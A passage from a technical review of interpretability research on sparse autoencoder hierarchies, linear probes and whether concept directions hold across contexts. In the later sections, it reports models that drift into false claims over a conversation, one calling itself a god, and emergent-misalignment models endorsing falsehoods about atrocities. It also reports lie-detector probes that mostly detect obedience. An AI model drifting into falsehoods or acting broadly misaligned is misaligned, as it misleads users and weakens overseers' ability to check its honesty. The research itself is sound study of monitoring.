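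Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

One such pair comes from an SAE for Pythia 160M. The first latent fires on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active, the score for the token "aim" rose by a similar amount. They call it "feature sharding" when several latents write nearly the same thing into the network but fire in different contexts. A grammarian might say that both latents detect determiners, so whether the pair is one concept or two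 again depends on the taxonomy.

### Telling the explanations apart

For a latent that fires on apparently unrelated things, the three explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Superposition | Dictionary too small | One cross-cutting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict activations on new texts | A description of the main feature misses stray cases | Each merged feature needs its own description | One description works, even in new subjects |
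| Check weak activations | Stray cases are mostly weak | Each merged feature can activate it strongly | The rule holds at every strength |
| Train a larger dictionary | Stray responses may remain | Separate latents replace it | A latent with the same rule can persist |
| Intervene on the latent | Mainly affects one feature | Affects each merged feature | Has a similar effect in every subject |

Predicting new activations is the most widely used test, and it catches mistakes that reading examples can't. Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 latents of Gemma 2 2B that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, and found that 82 of them fired on half or fewer of the new texts. People judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. These latents follow a different rule from the one readers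 see in the examples.

Weak activations need a separate check, because labels usually come from strong ones. In Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, most of the weak activations were on other text, which is roughly what superposition predicts. The "transform" family looks different. In the largest dictionary, the latent for electrical transformers still fires weakly on the list of mathematical transforms and on the autobots question, although both subjects have latents of their own. These texts are connected by a name, whereas stray responses from overlapping directions could fall on any subject. That favours the word-form reading, though two hand-picked examples are limited evidence.

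Interventions can show whether a network uses a unit for the concepts in its label. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing neurons that prefer the first sense of a word raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Replacing the same number of neurons that don't distinguish the senses lowered perplexity by 0.07 on the first set of sentences and raised it by 0.17 on the second. If those neurons had been storing both meanings in compressed form, replacing them should have raised perplexity on both sets. But the test replaced only 142 neurons per group, so other neurons may have compensated.

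## Can trees or graphs of features represent overlapping taxonomies?

An ordinary SAE's dictionary is a flat list, so it may have latents for "mammal", "sea animal" and "dolphin" with nothing connecting them. Its loss also doesn't reward keeping "mammal" active on dolphins once the "dolphin" latent can reconstruct what "mammal" would have contributed, which is how feature absorption starts. Several research groups have therefore built SAEs with some structure among the latents. The structures differ in whether a dolphin can be both a mammal and a sea animal.

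### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, order the dictionary from broad to narrow. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five nested sizes. The main part of the loss adds up the errors:

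$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n} \lVert a - \hat a_n \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat a_n$ is the reconstruction from the first $n$ latents.

Suppose the activation for a dolphin is $f_M + f_S + f_D$, the sum of a "mammal" direction, a "sea animal" direction and a direction for whatever is particular to dolphins, all orthogonal and of length 1. An ordinary SAE can use one active latent instead of three by pointing its "dolphin" latent along the whole sum. In a Matryoshka SAE with "mammal" and "sea animal" in the smallest group and "dolphin" in a later one, switching off the two broad latents would raise the smallest group's squared error from 1 to 3, so the nested loss tends to keep them on.

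With an average of 40 active latents, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE, while the variance explained fell only from 72% to 70%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that separate training runs may still learn different latents, despite the nesting.

A Matryoshka SAE assumes that broad latents come before narrow ones, but it doesn't assign parents, so "dolphin" can follow both "mammal" and "sea animal". Bussmann and colleagues drew links between latents by comparing when the latents fired. Some latents had several likely parents, and they kept only the strongest one to make the diagram readable. Such a diagram would put "dolphin" under "mammal" or "sea animal", but not both.

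### What a tree must drop or duplicate

In a tree, each latent has at most one parent. This is the hierarchic thesis applied to a dictionary, and it leaves three ways to place a dolphin:

- Put "dolphin" under "mammal" and drop its link to "sea animal".
- Have two "dolphin" latents, one under each parent.
- Put "sea mammal" under "mammal" and "dolphin" under that, with separate latents elsewhere for sea birds and other sea animals.

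The last option keeps all the information but repeats one taxonomy inside the other. CrossCat found four biological and four ecological groups in its table of animals. A graph can represent these with eight latents. A tree that divides each biological group by ecology needs up to 4 + 16 = 20, and none of them represents sea animals in general.

Dropping a link only removes the connection from the tree, so the "sea animal" latent can still fire on dolphins. The tree becomes a real restriction if sibling categories also exclude one another, as they do in the standard version of *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Its simulated data have 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 form 128 trees. If "mammal" and "sea animal" were siblings under "animal" in one of these trees, no input could have both. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best on this benchmark, but they were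 tested on trees whose sibling categories never overlap.

### Tree SAE

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the tree into training. They arrange the latents in layers, and each latent has either no parent or one parent from an earlier layer. A latent with a parent can fire only when its parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the earlier layers must also reconstruct the activation by themselves.

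Training periodically takes latents that have stopped firing and assigns them to parents that fire often or whose inputs still have large errors. Each reassigned latent then learns something that fits under its new parent. Because training doesn't choose a parent by comparing the candidates for a given child, whether "dolphin" ends up under "mammal" or "sea animal" could depend on which of the two had the larger error when a spare latent became available.

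Cao and colleagues argue that earlier work relied too much on activation coverage, the requirement that a parent be active whenever its child is. One of their latents fires on words for times, such as "today" and "morning". Under coverage alone, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child, because the time latent also fired weakly on those words.

They added a reconstruction condition to exclude such pairs. For each child, they trained a linear probe to find the direction of its concept, then checked whether the parent and child directions were both among the five dictionary directions closest to the probe. This condition isn't enough alone either. The probe for a latent that fires on "Monday" was closer to a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time latent.

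On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, the Tree SAE had a larger share of pairs that met both conditions than TopK, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs, the last of which select active latents one at a time. Its absorption was about as low as that of Matryoshka SAEs. Some pairs in its tree still failed the reconstruction condition, and more of its latents never fired.

Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time on average. If "animal" had both "mammal" and "sea animal" as children, those two would fire together on every dolphin. The low average suggests that most parents in the tree have children from only one taxonomy, though there could be exceptions.

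### Comparing whole sets of parents

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) allow a latent to have up to three parents. Their Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE) compares whole sets of parents, including the empty set, instead of adding parents one at a time, because a link that looks good on its own may be redundant alongside another.

A set of parents must pass three tests. All the parents must be active together on at least 40% of the inputs where the child is active. Their combined contribution must also resemble the child's, which the method scores as

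$$S(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \bigr\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert^2}$$

where $c$ is the child, $P$ is the set of parents, and the averages cover inputs where the child is active. The set has to beat every smaller set within it, and every other candidate set of the same size, by at least 0.001. Finally, the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, so that a mere copy of a parent doesn't count.

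Suppose an SAE has partly absorbed the dolphin's broader features. On a dolphin, "mammal" and "sea animal" each fire at strength ½, and the "dolphin" latent contributes $\tfrac12 f_M + \tfrac12 f_S + f_D$, so the total is still correct. The score for a set of parents is 1/3 for both together, 1/6 for either one alone and 0 for no parents. Adding the "dolphin" latent to both parents removes the remaining error. AG-SAE would therefore give "dolphin" both parents.

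The score depends on that overlap in direction. If the SAE had separated the features perfectly, the "dolphin" latent would contribute only $f_D$, its parents would fire at full strength, and the score would be −2. AG-SAE would then reject the pair, even though every dolphin is both a mammal and a sea animal.

The coverage test could also miss a latent's parents when they depend on context, such as the subject of the text. Suppose "mammal" and "sea animal" are each active on 60% of mentions of dolphins, independently of each other. Either parent would pass the test alone, but both are active together on only 36% of mentions, which is below the threshold, so the dolphin latent could lose one of them.

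### Results with several parents

Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on simulated data with 24 features. Eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two, and a child could be active only when all its parents were. AG-SAE recovered every feature and every set of parents. It also rejected all 32 false relations the researchers had prepared, such as links to a grandparent. Tree SAE and HSAE, a method from Luo, Zhan and colleagues' *From Atoms to Trees* (2026), each got two of the eight single-parent cases right. Both methods give each latent at most one parent, so neither could get the two-parent cases right.

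The simulation was easy in some respects. It had as many dimensions as features, so it needed no superposition, and an ordinary SAE also found all 24 features. Related features had overlapping directions, which suits AG-SAE's score. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used a harder simulation, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. None of 200 ordinary SAEs recovered all the features, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. The cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7. Changing how many features had a parent made little difference. A better method of linking latents won't help if the dictionary has no good latent for "mammal" or "sea animal".

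On Gemma 2 2B, AG-SAE learned 30,718 active latents, about 65% of which had no links. Of the 7,091 that had a parent, 1,670 (24%) had more than one. Shen and colleagues checked samples of links from each method on new data. They tested whether the parents predicted the child's contribution better than alternative sets did, and whether the child added information. They also had a language model judge from descriptions of the latents whether the relation made sense.

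| Method | Parents allowed | One parent, judged sensible | Several parents, judged sensible | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | Up to three | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAEs, links added afterwards | Up to three | 69.1% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, links added afterwards | Several | 30.4% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| HSAE | One | 56.9% | – | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | One | 23.3% | – | 18.8% |

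The last column mixes different kinds of links, since HSAE and Tree SAE have only single-parent ones. For single-parent links alone, AG-SAE's figure is 74%, so its lead over HSAE is larger than it appears in the table. But two of the three checks closely resemble the tests AG-SAE uses to choose parents. The third check, the language model's judgments, is more independent, and AG-SAE's lead is smaller on it. Tree SAE does much worse here than in Cao and colleagues' own tests, which used a different language model and a different standard for a good pair.

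One latent with three parents fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its parents fire on appellate language, on the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties to a case. All three parents were active at 442 of the 484 places where the child was. The child was active at 442 of the 448 places where all three parents were, but at no more than 38% of the places where any single parent was. The parent for "appeal" also fires on non-legal uses of the word, so the child combines a category based on word form with others based on meaning.

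This differs somewhat from a dolphin having two parents, because every dolphin is fully a mammal and fully a sea animal. The instructions for judging multi-parent links only required the parents to cover the child's meaning between them, and said that no single parent had to contain the whole child. Some of the 1,670 latents may therefore be combinations of ideas, as "red triangle" combines "red" and "triangle", rather than members of several overlapping categories.

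### Hierarchy or co-occurrence?

If nearly every photograph of a dolphin shows water, a "water" latent will nearly always be active when a "dolphin" latent is. A graph built from activations alone may then make "water" a parent of "dolphin". *CFM* (2026), which describes a vision model, links latents in roughly this way, using a threshold of 0.75 on a weighted conditional probability. It allows a latent to have several parents.

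*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets further requirements. A parent should be more general than its child, and children of the same parent should resemble one another. "Water" might fail the second requirement if its other children were bridges and drinking glasses. On average, a parent should also fire at least as strongly as its child, and more strongly when the child fires more strongly. When a parent is active, at least one of its children should often be active too.

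They applied these standards to six types of SAE trained on the activations of image models. The latents of an ordinary TopK SAE already formed sensible groups, with parents usually more general than their children. But most of the hierarchies had only two levels, and a parent often activated more weakly when its child activated strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this a "soft" form of absorption, because the parent weakens without switching off. Another type, H-SAE, has a fixed hierarchy built in. Its parents and children fired together reliably, but the children were generally no more specific than their parents.

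The deepest graph came from a Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. The SAE was trained on the image model CLIP, and its graph had about 3,341 linked latents and 6,170 links. A tree has fewer links than latents, so turning this graph into trees would require dropping at least 2,830 links, or 46%. Some of those links may be coincidences, since the graph was drawn from co-activation, but a single-parent rule would remove links whether or not they were coincidences.

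That graph groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from images paired with text, and Grandien and colleagues attribute this grouping to the shared word. They also count a tennis racket as a child of "tennis", although a racket isn't a kind of tennis. The same type of link can therefore connect something to a broader kind, an activity it's used in or a name it shares.

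### Links without taxonomies

A graph can connect "dolphin" to both "mammal" and "sea animal", but its links are unlabeled, so it doesn't show that "mammal" belongs in one taxonomy with "bird" and "sea animal" in another with "flying animal". None of these methods sorts latents into separate taxonomies the way CrossCat sorts properties into views. The "feature families" in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) group a parent with its children by how often they occur together, but an "animal" family could contain both biological groups and habitats.

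Categories that never apply to the same thing may belong to the same taxonomy. Among a dolphin, a bat, a penguin and an eagle, no animal is both a mammal and a bird, or both a sea animal and a flying animal, but every other pair of these categories has an animal in common. This pattern separates the categories into two taxonomies. With only the dolphin and the eagle, "mammal" excludes "flying animal" as well as "bird", so either could belong to the same taxonomy as "mammal".

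The data would therefore need to include enough animals that break the usual associations. Each activation would also need to concern only one animal, because a text about dolphins and eagles could activate all four categories at once. CrossCat could then look for views in a table with a row for each animal and a column for each latent. It would still put each latent in only one view, which doesn't suit a property like blubber.

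Even a correct sorting wouldn't show when the network uses each taxonomy. To learn that, researchers would have to test the network on the same animals in different tasks, such as answering questions about a dolphin's liver and about how it moves, and record which broad latents affect each answer.

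## Does a concept keep one direction across contexts?

Linear probes avoid one problem with SAEs, because a probe doesn't need a complete list of features. Researchers can train one probe for "mammal" and another for "sea animal" on the same activations, even though the categories overlap, and neither result depends on the other or on the size of a dictionary. Problems arise when researchers treat a probe's direction as the concept's direction and apply it to new kinds of text, because this assumes that the concept has the same single direction in every context.

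### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot a + b$ from an activation $a$ and answers yes if the score is positive. In a layer with $d$ dimensions, training can adjust $d+1$ numbers: the $d$ entries of $w$ and the constant $b$. Take $d+1$ activations, give each a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ in any way you like, and require

$$w \cdot a_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d+1$$

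These are $d+1$ equations with $d+1$ unknowns. They have a solution if the activations are in general position, meaning that no three lie on one line, no four lie on one plane, and so on. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit any division of 4,000 objects into two groups, even one decided by coin tosses.

With $d+2$ points, there is always at least one division that a probe cannot fit. On a flat sheet, for example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. But a probe can still fit most divisions until the number of points reaches $2(d+1)$, or 8,194 for this layer, when it can fit half of them.

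Highly structured activations are not in general position, so some probe failures are informative. In the grid of coloured shapes, the vectors for "blue square" and "red circle" have the same sum as those for "blue circle" and "red square". A linear probe's scores for the two pairs therefore have equal totals. To classify both members of the first pair as positive and both members of the second as negative, the probe would need a positive total for the first pair and a negative total for the second, so no linear probe can learn this division, however many dimensions the layer has.

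Researchers usually test a probe on objects outside its training data to check that it hasn't just memorised its training labels. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would be right about half the time on new objects. This test isn't enough for language, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe for parts of speech could do well by memorising each word's usual label.

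The standard remedy comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this "control task" only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The figures below are for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

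| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task but differ in how well they learn random labels, and therefore in selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies. Layers also differ in selectivity. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

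*Understanding AI from the Inside* presents control tasks as the way to check a probe, but these tasks, which use random labels, catch only memorisation. Random labels have no connection with any real property, so a probe that detects the wrong real property can still pass with high selectivity.

Controls can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On average, the real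 probes' AUROC was about 0.28 higher than the control's in a Llama model and about 0.26 higher in a Qwen model.

### Removing a direction

If a concept had only one direction, deleting that direction should leave nothing for a second probe to find. Ravfogel and colleagues expected the second probe to still find something, and in 2020 they introduced a method based on that expectation. They trained a probe for gender on word embeddings, removed the part of every embedding along the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process.

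A small example shows why removing one direction often isn't enough. Suppose the activations of insects average $(1, 1)$ and those of other animals average $(-1, -1)$, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The best probe gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, using the direction $(1, 4)$, and is right 98.7% of the time. Removing that direction leaves only the direction $(4, -1)$, but insects still have a higher average along it, so a second probe is right 77% of the time.

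Removing $(1, 1)$, the direction between the two averages, would have made the groups indistinguishable. So even in a single context, "the direction of the concept" could mean the direction that reads it best or the one that separates the averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous range of directions between these two in three model families, and found that different directions were best for probing a concept and for steering the model.

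A concept with more than two values can need more than one direction. The ten digits, for example, have ten average activations, which can differ along up to nine directions. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which studies arithmetic in language models, the subspaces found by probes had a median of nine dimensions and a maximum of 199. Probes succeeded in 89% of the 1,620 cases tested. But the subspaces of most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would predict, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits. A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the subspace it finds is specific to one concept.

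Overlapping categories can share directions too. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average activation of auxiliaries such as "has" from the activations of verbs in the language model RoBERTa. A probe's accuracy on verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the verb average from auxiliaries lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%, and random vectors made little difference. The result shows that the probe relied on something the two categories share. It doesn't show that the subtraction erased the information, since adding the same vector back would restore every activation.

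### The same shape in red and in blue

None of these tests compares a concept's direction in one context with its direction in another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates two claims that people tend to confuse when they interpret probing results: that a linear classifier can distinguish a concept's values, and that changing the value always moves the activation in the same direction. The first can be true even if the second is false.

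Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure the second claim with coloured shapes. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference for blue shapes. Their score for how well the shape direction survives a change of colour is the cosine similarity

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}} \rVert\, \lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}$$

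When activations are exact sums of a colour vector and a shape vector, the two differences are equal and $\alpha$ is 1. If colour and shape also interact, so that $u_{\text{blue}} = s + e$ and $u_{\text{red}} = s - e$, with $e$ perpendicular to $s$ and half as long, then $\alpha$ is $(1 - 0.25)/(1 + 0.25)$, or 0.6.

The score predicts what happens to a probe trained on red shapes and applied to blue ones. If the scores of the blue shapes have a normal spread of $\sigma$, its error rate is about

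$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Say the fraction in the formula is 2. The probe is then wrong on 2.3% of blue shapes if $\alpha$ is 1, on 11.5% if it is 0.6, and on half of them if it is 0. The formula also assumes that somebody resets the threshold to suit blue shapes, which a researcher who moves a probe to an unfamiliar context may not be able to do.

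When Yang and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of coloured objects, $\alpha$ rose and fell during training and settled well below 1, although earlier theories predicted that it would reach 1. In their own theory, which they solve exactly for simple linear networks, the final value depends on how strongly colour and shape interact in the inputs and in the training targets. It reaches 1 only if colour and shape don't interact in the inputs or don't interact in the targets. Labels that people design for a classification task often meet this condition, but the targets of next-token prediction don't necessarily meet it.

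They also prove that two common kinds of nonlinear function weaken the alignment, at least in very wide networks. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 E2B with 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish equivalent, using 80 word pairs for each. Switching off the nonlinearity in the block just before the measured layer raised the alignment for all 18 concepts. The accuracy of transferred probes improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. This gain is small, so most of the misalignment probably has other causes.

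A concept's direction can differ much more between ordinary text contexts than between red and blue. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked for the direction that most promotes words related to a concept in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal across contexts, and a direction moved to a new context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) placed different prefixes before object names. In a Llama model, two of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of −0.04, yet each predicted labels for new objects well. In Gemma, the directions were only partly distinct.

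### Factuality over a conversation

Truth seems more likely to have a fixed direction, because whether sound travels through a vacuum doesn't depend on who is talking. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

The researchers wrote yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. They ran the model on each question with both answers and recorded its activation on the word "Yes" or "No", so each question supplied one factual and one non-factual activation. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations from 90% of a set of generic questions, mostly basic science, and kept the rest for testing. They found an "ethics" direction in the same way, using a set of questions about right and wrong.

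To follow a direction through a conversation, they inserted the questions at different points and computed a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \bigl[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer. A negative margin means that the probe scores the other answers higher than the factual ones overall.

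In the first test, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. Two examples of false answers followed. The factuality and ethics margins both became negative within these three exchanges. Qwen3 14B, a smaller model from another family, showed the same reversal with more noise.

Lampinen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probe's direction might track whichever answer the model is expected to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore refitted the factuality direction on generic questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to pick out the factual answer in both, and used this stricter version from then on.

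They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not generated. One was a published exchange with a chatbot about its own consciousness. In the other, a model starts by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic fell below zero. The effect appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the layers, and continued through the later ones.

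The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. The table gives the share that were correct:

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness questions are a weak test on their own, since some philosophers would dispute the right answers. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal on them is complete. Gemma's 12B version showed the same pattern as the 27B version, but more weakly, and the 4B version changed little.

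Researchers usually assume that an SAE latent keeps the same meaning throughout a text. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this assumption should be checked, because a direction can reverse halfway through a conversation.

### The concept, the role or the probe

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. A lasting change in what the model had stored about consciousness would be unlikely to reverse at every turn. Science-fiction stories, even one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect than conversations. At the end of the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid part of the shift.

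Role-play explains when the readings change, but not what the direction measures. If the readings change with the speaker, the direction may track something like "what this speaker would assert", which is narrower than truth. The opposite-day examples in the training data rule out only one alternative of this kind.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for others. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. After checking by hand, they had 8,916 answers. They then placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

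In another test, the true answer broke the prompt's instructions and the false answer followed them. For example, the prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe would score the right answer in round brackets against a wrong answer in square brackets. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with probes named after their first authors. A value near 0 means the probe nearly always scores the false answer higher.

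| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| von Klinski | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The right-hand column suggests that the first four had largely learned to detect compliance with instructions. Compliance correlates with truth in most training data, which would explain why they look like decent lie detectors in the left-hand column.

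The new probe is also a linear classifier, and it differs from the adapted Marks/Bürger probe mainly in its training examples, which include an extra topic and questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect score against obedience is unsurprising because its training data covered that conflict. Its score of 0.976 on character prompts is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters. On the other two models, including Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC never fell below 0.900. So one fixed direction can separate true from false answers across many roles in the model that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

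That makes it less likely that the model's direction for truth changed, and more likely that the earlier direction was too narrow. But in one study the characters came from a one-line prompt and answered one question, while in the other the reversals built up over several exchanges. Von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work, and they expect to find further confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 on the character prompts.

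Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then presented falsehoods that people of the time accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They measured the model's representations with a probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model to play the character raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, though the model stayed in character almost all the time. The role still had some effect, since falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected.

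Lampinen and colleagues found much larger shifts. Who makes the statements probably doesn't explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues measured answers given in the model's own voice, while Sturgeon and colleagues used statements from the user. But the latter's results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn. The two studies also used different models, probes and ways of setting up the role, so the cause remains unclear.

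The change was deeper in models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A truth probe trained on the misaligned Llama had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with one trained on the original, an angle of about 55 degrees, whereas fine-tuning on characters left the probe's direction nearly unchanged. The direction for truth can therefore move, though in this case moving it that far required changing the model's weights.

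### How context moves a word

A concept's relations to other concepts might stay the same even while its position shifts, so a fixed direction is only one kind of stability. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied these relations in 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

They put about 1,000 words into six short prompts. One is a neutral instruction to think of the concept, and the other five mention its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. For each word, they computed a displacement by subtracting its activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in one of the other five.

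A prompt moves different words in partly different directions. Hu and colleagues found that the main axis of variation in these displacements accounts for only 7% to 15% of the variance, so no single direction dominates. The displacements still have much in common, because by the paper's measure of spread a typical one lies 38 to 50 degrees from the average, while random directions would lie at about 90 degrees. One vector is therefore a usable approximation of the prompt's effect, but it misses a large part specific to each word.

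Abstract words varied more than concrete words in the direction they moved, with correlations between concreteness and this variation of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32.

Hu and colleagues compared models by first tabulating, for each model, how similar each word's activation is to every other word's. They then scored how well each pair of tables agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, using centred kernel alignment. Rotating one model's activation space relative to the other's doesn't change this score. The score stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models at matching depths, with a modest drop near the final layers. Scrambling the contexts lowered it substantially, so shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain the agreement.

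They also used one model to predict displacements in another. Suppose "violin" moves much like "cello" and a little like "drum" in Qwen2.5 7B. The method predicts its displacement in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging Llama's displacements for "cello" and "drum", weighted by those similarities. On the held-out fifth of the words, the predictions matched the true displacements better than two random baselines did, in both size and direction.

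This is good evidence that context affects words similarly in different models, but weaker evidence that a concept's relations stay the same across contexts, because the comparisons are between models. In an extreme case, a prompt might rotate every activation by 90 degrees in some plane. All similarities between words would stay the same, and two models that both did this would match perfectly, but a probe fitted beforehand along one axis of that plane would now measure what used to lie along the other.

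So probes can fail even when relations stay stable. But stable relations alone can't explain what happened in the conversations. A single rotation applied to everything would have reversed the generic facts along with the claims about chakras, but the generic facts didn't reverse. Context seems to act selectively, as it does on the individual words in Hu and colleagues' prompts.

### Learning a second grouping

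These contexts all affect a model after training. Training data can also group the same things one way at first and another way later. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Taxonomies* with made-up words, so that no model could know the groupings beforehand.

The experiment uses eight invented entities, grouped into categories by a tree that branches three times. Sentences describe the entities' properties, such as that a "bisder" "gruffles deakly", but never name the categories. Two entities in the same smallest category share six properties, two that meet one branch higher share four, and any other pair shares two. The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of two partly trained models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B.

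They then checked whether the models generalised along the tree. One entity had an extra property $P$ that the training text never stated of its partner in the same smallest category. Each of the six entities outside that category had a control property $C_i$ of its own. The measure, which they call the induction advantage, is

$$\log p(P \mid \text{partner}) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \log p(C_i \mid \text{partner})$$

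averaged over several sentence patterns. A positive value means that the model extends a property more readily within a category than across categories. Both models learned to do this, and the effect vanished when the training text left out the shared properties. Clustering the activations for the eight names recovered the whole tree in OLMo and nearly all of it in Pythia.

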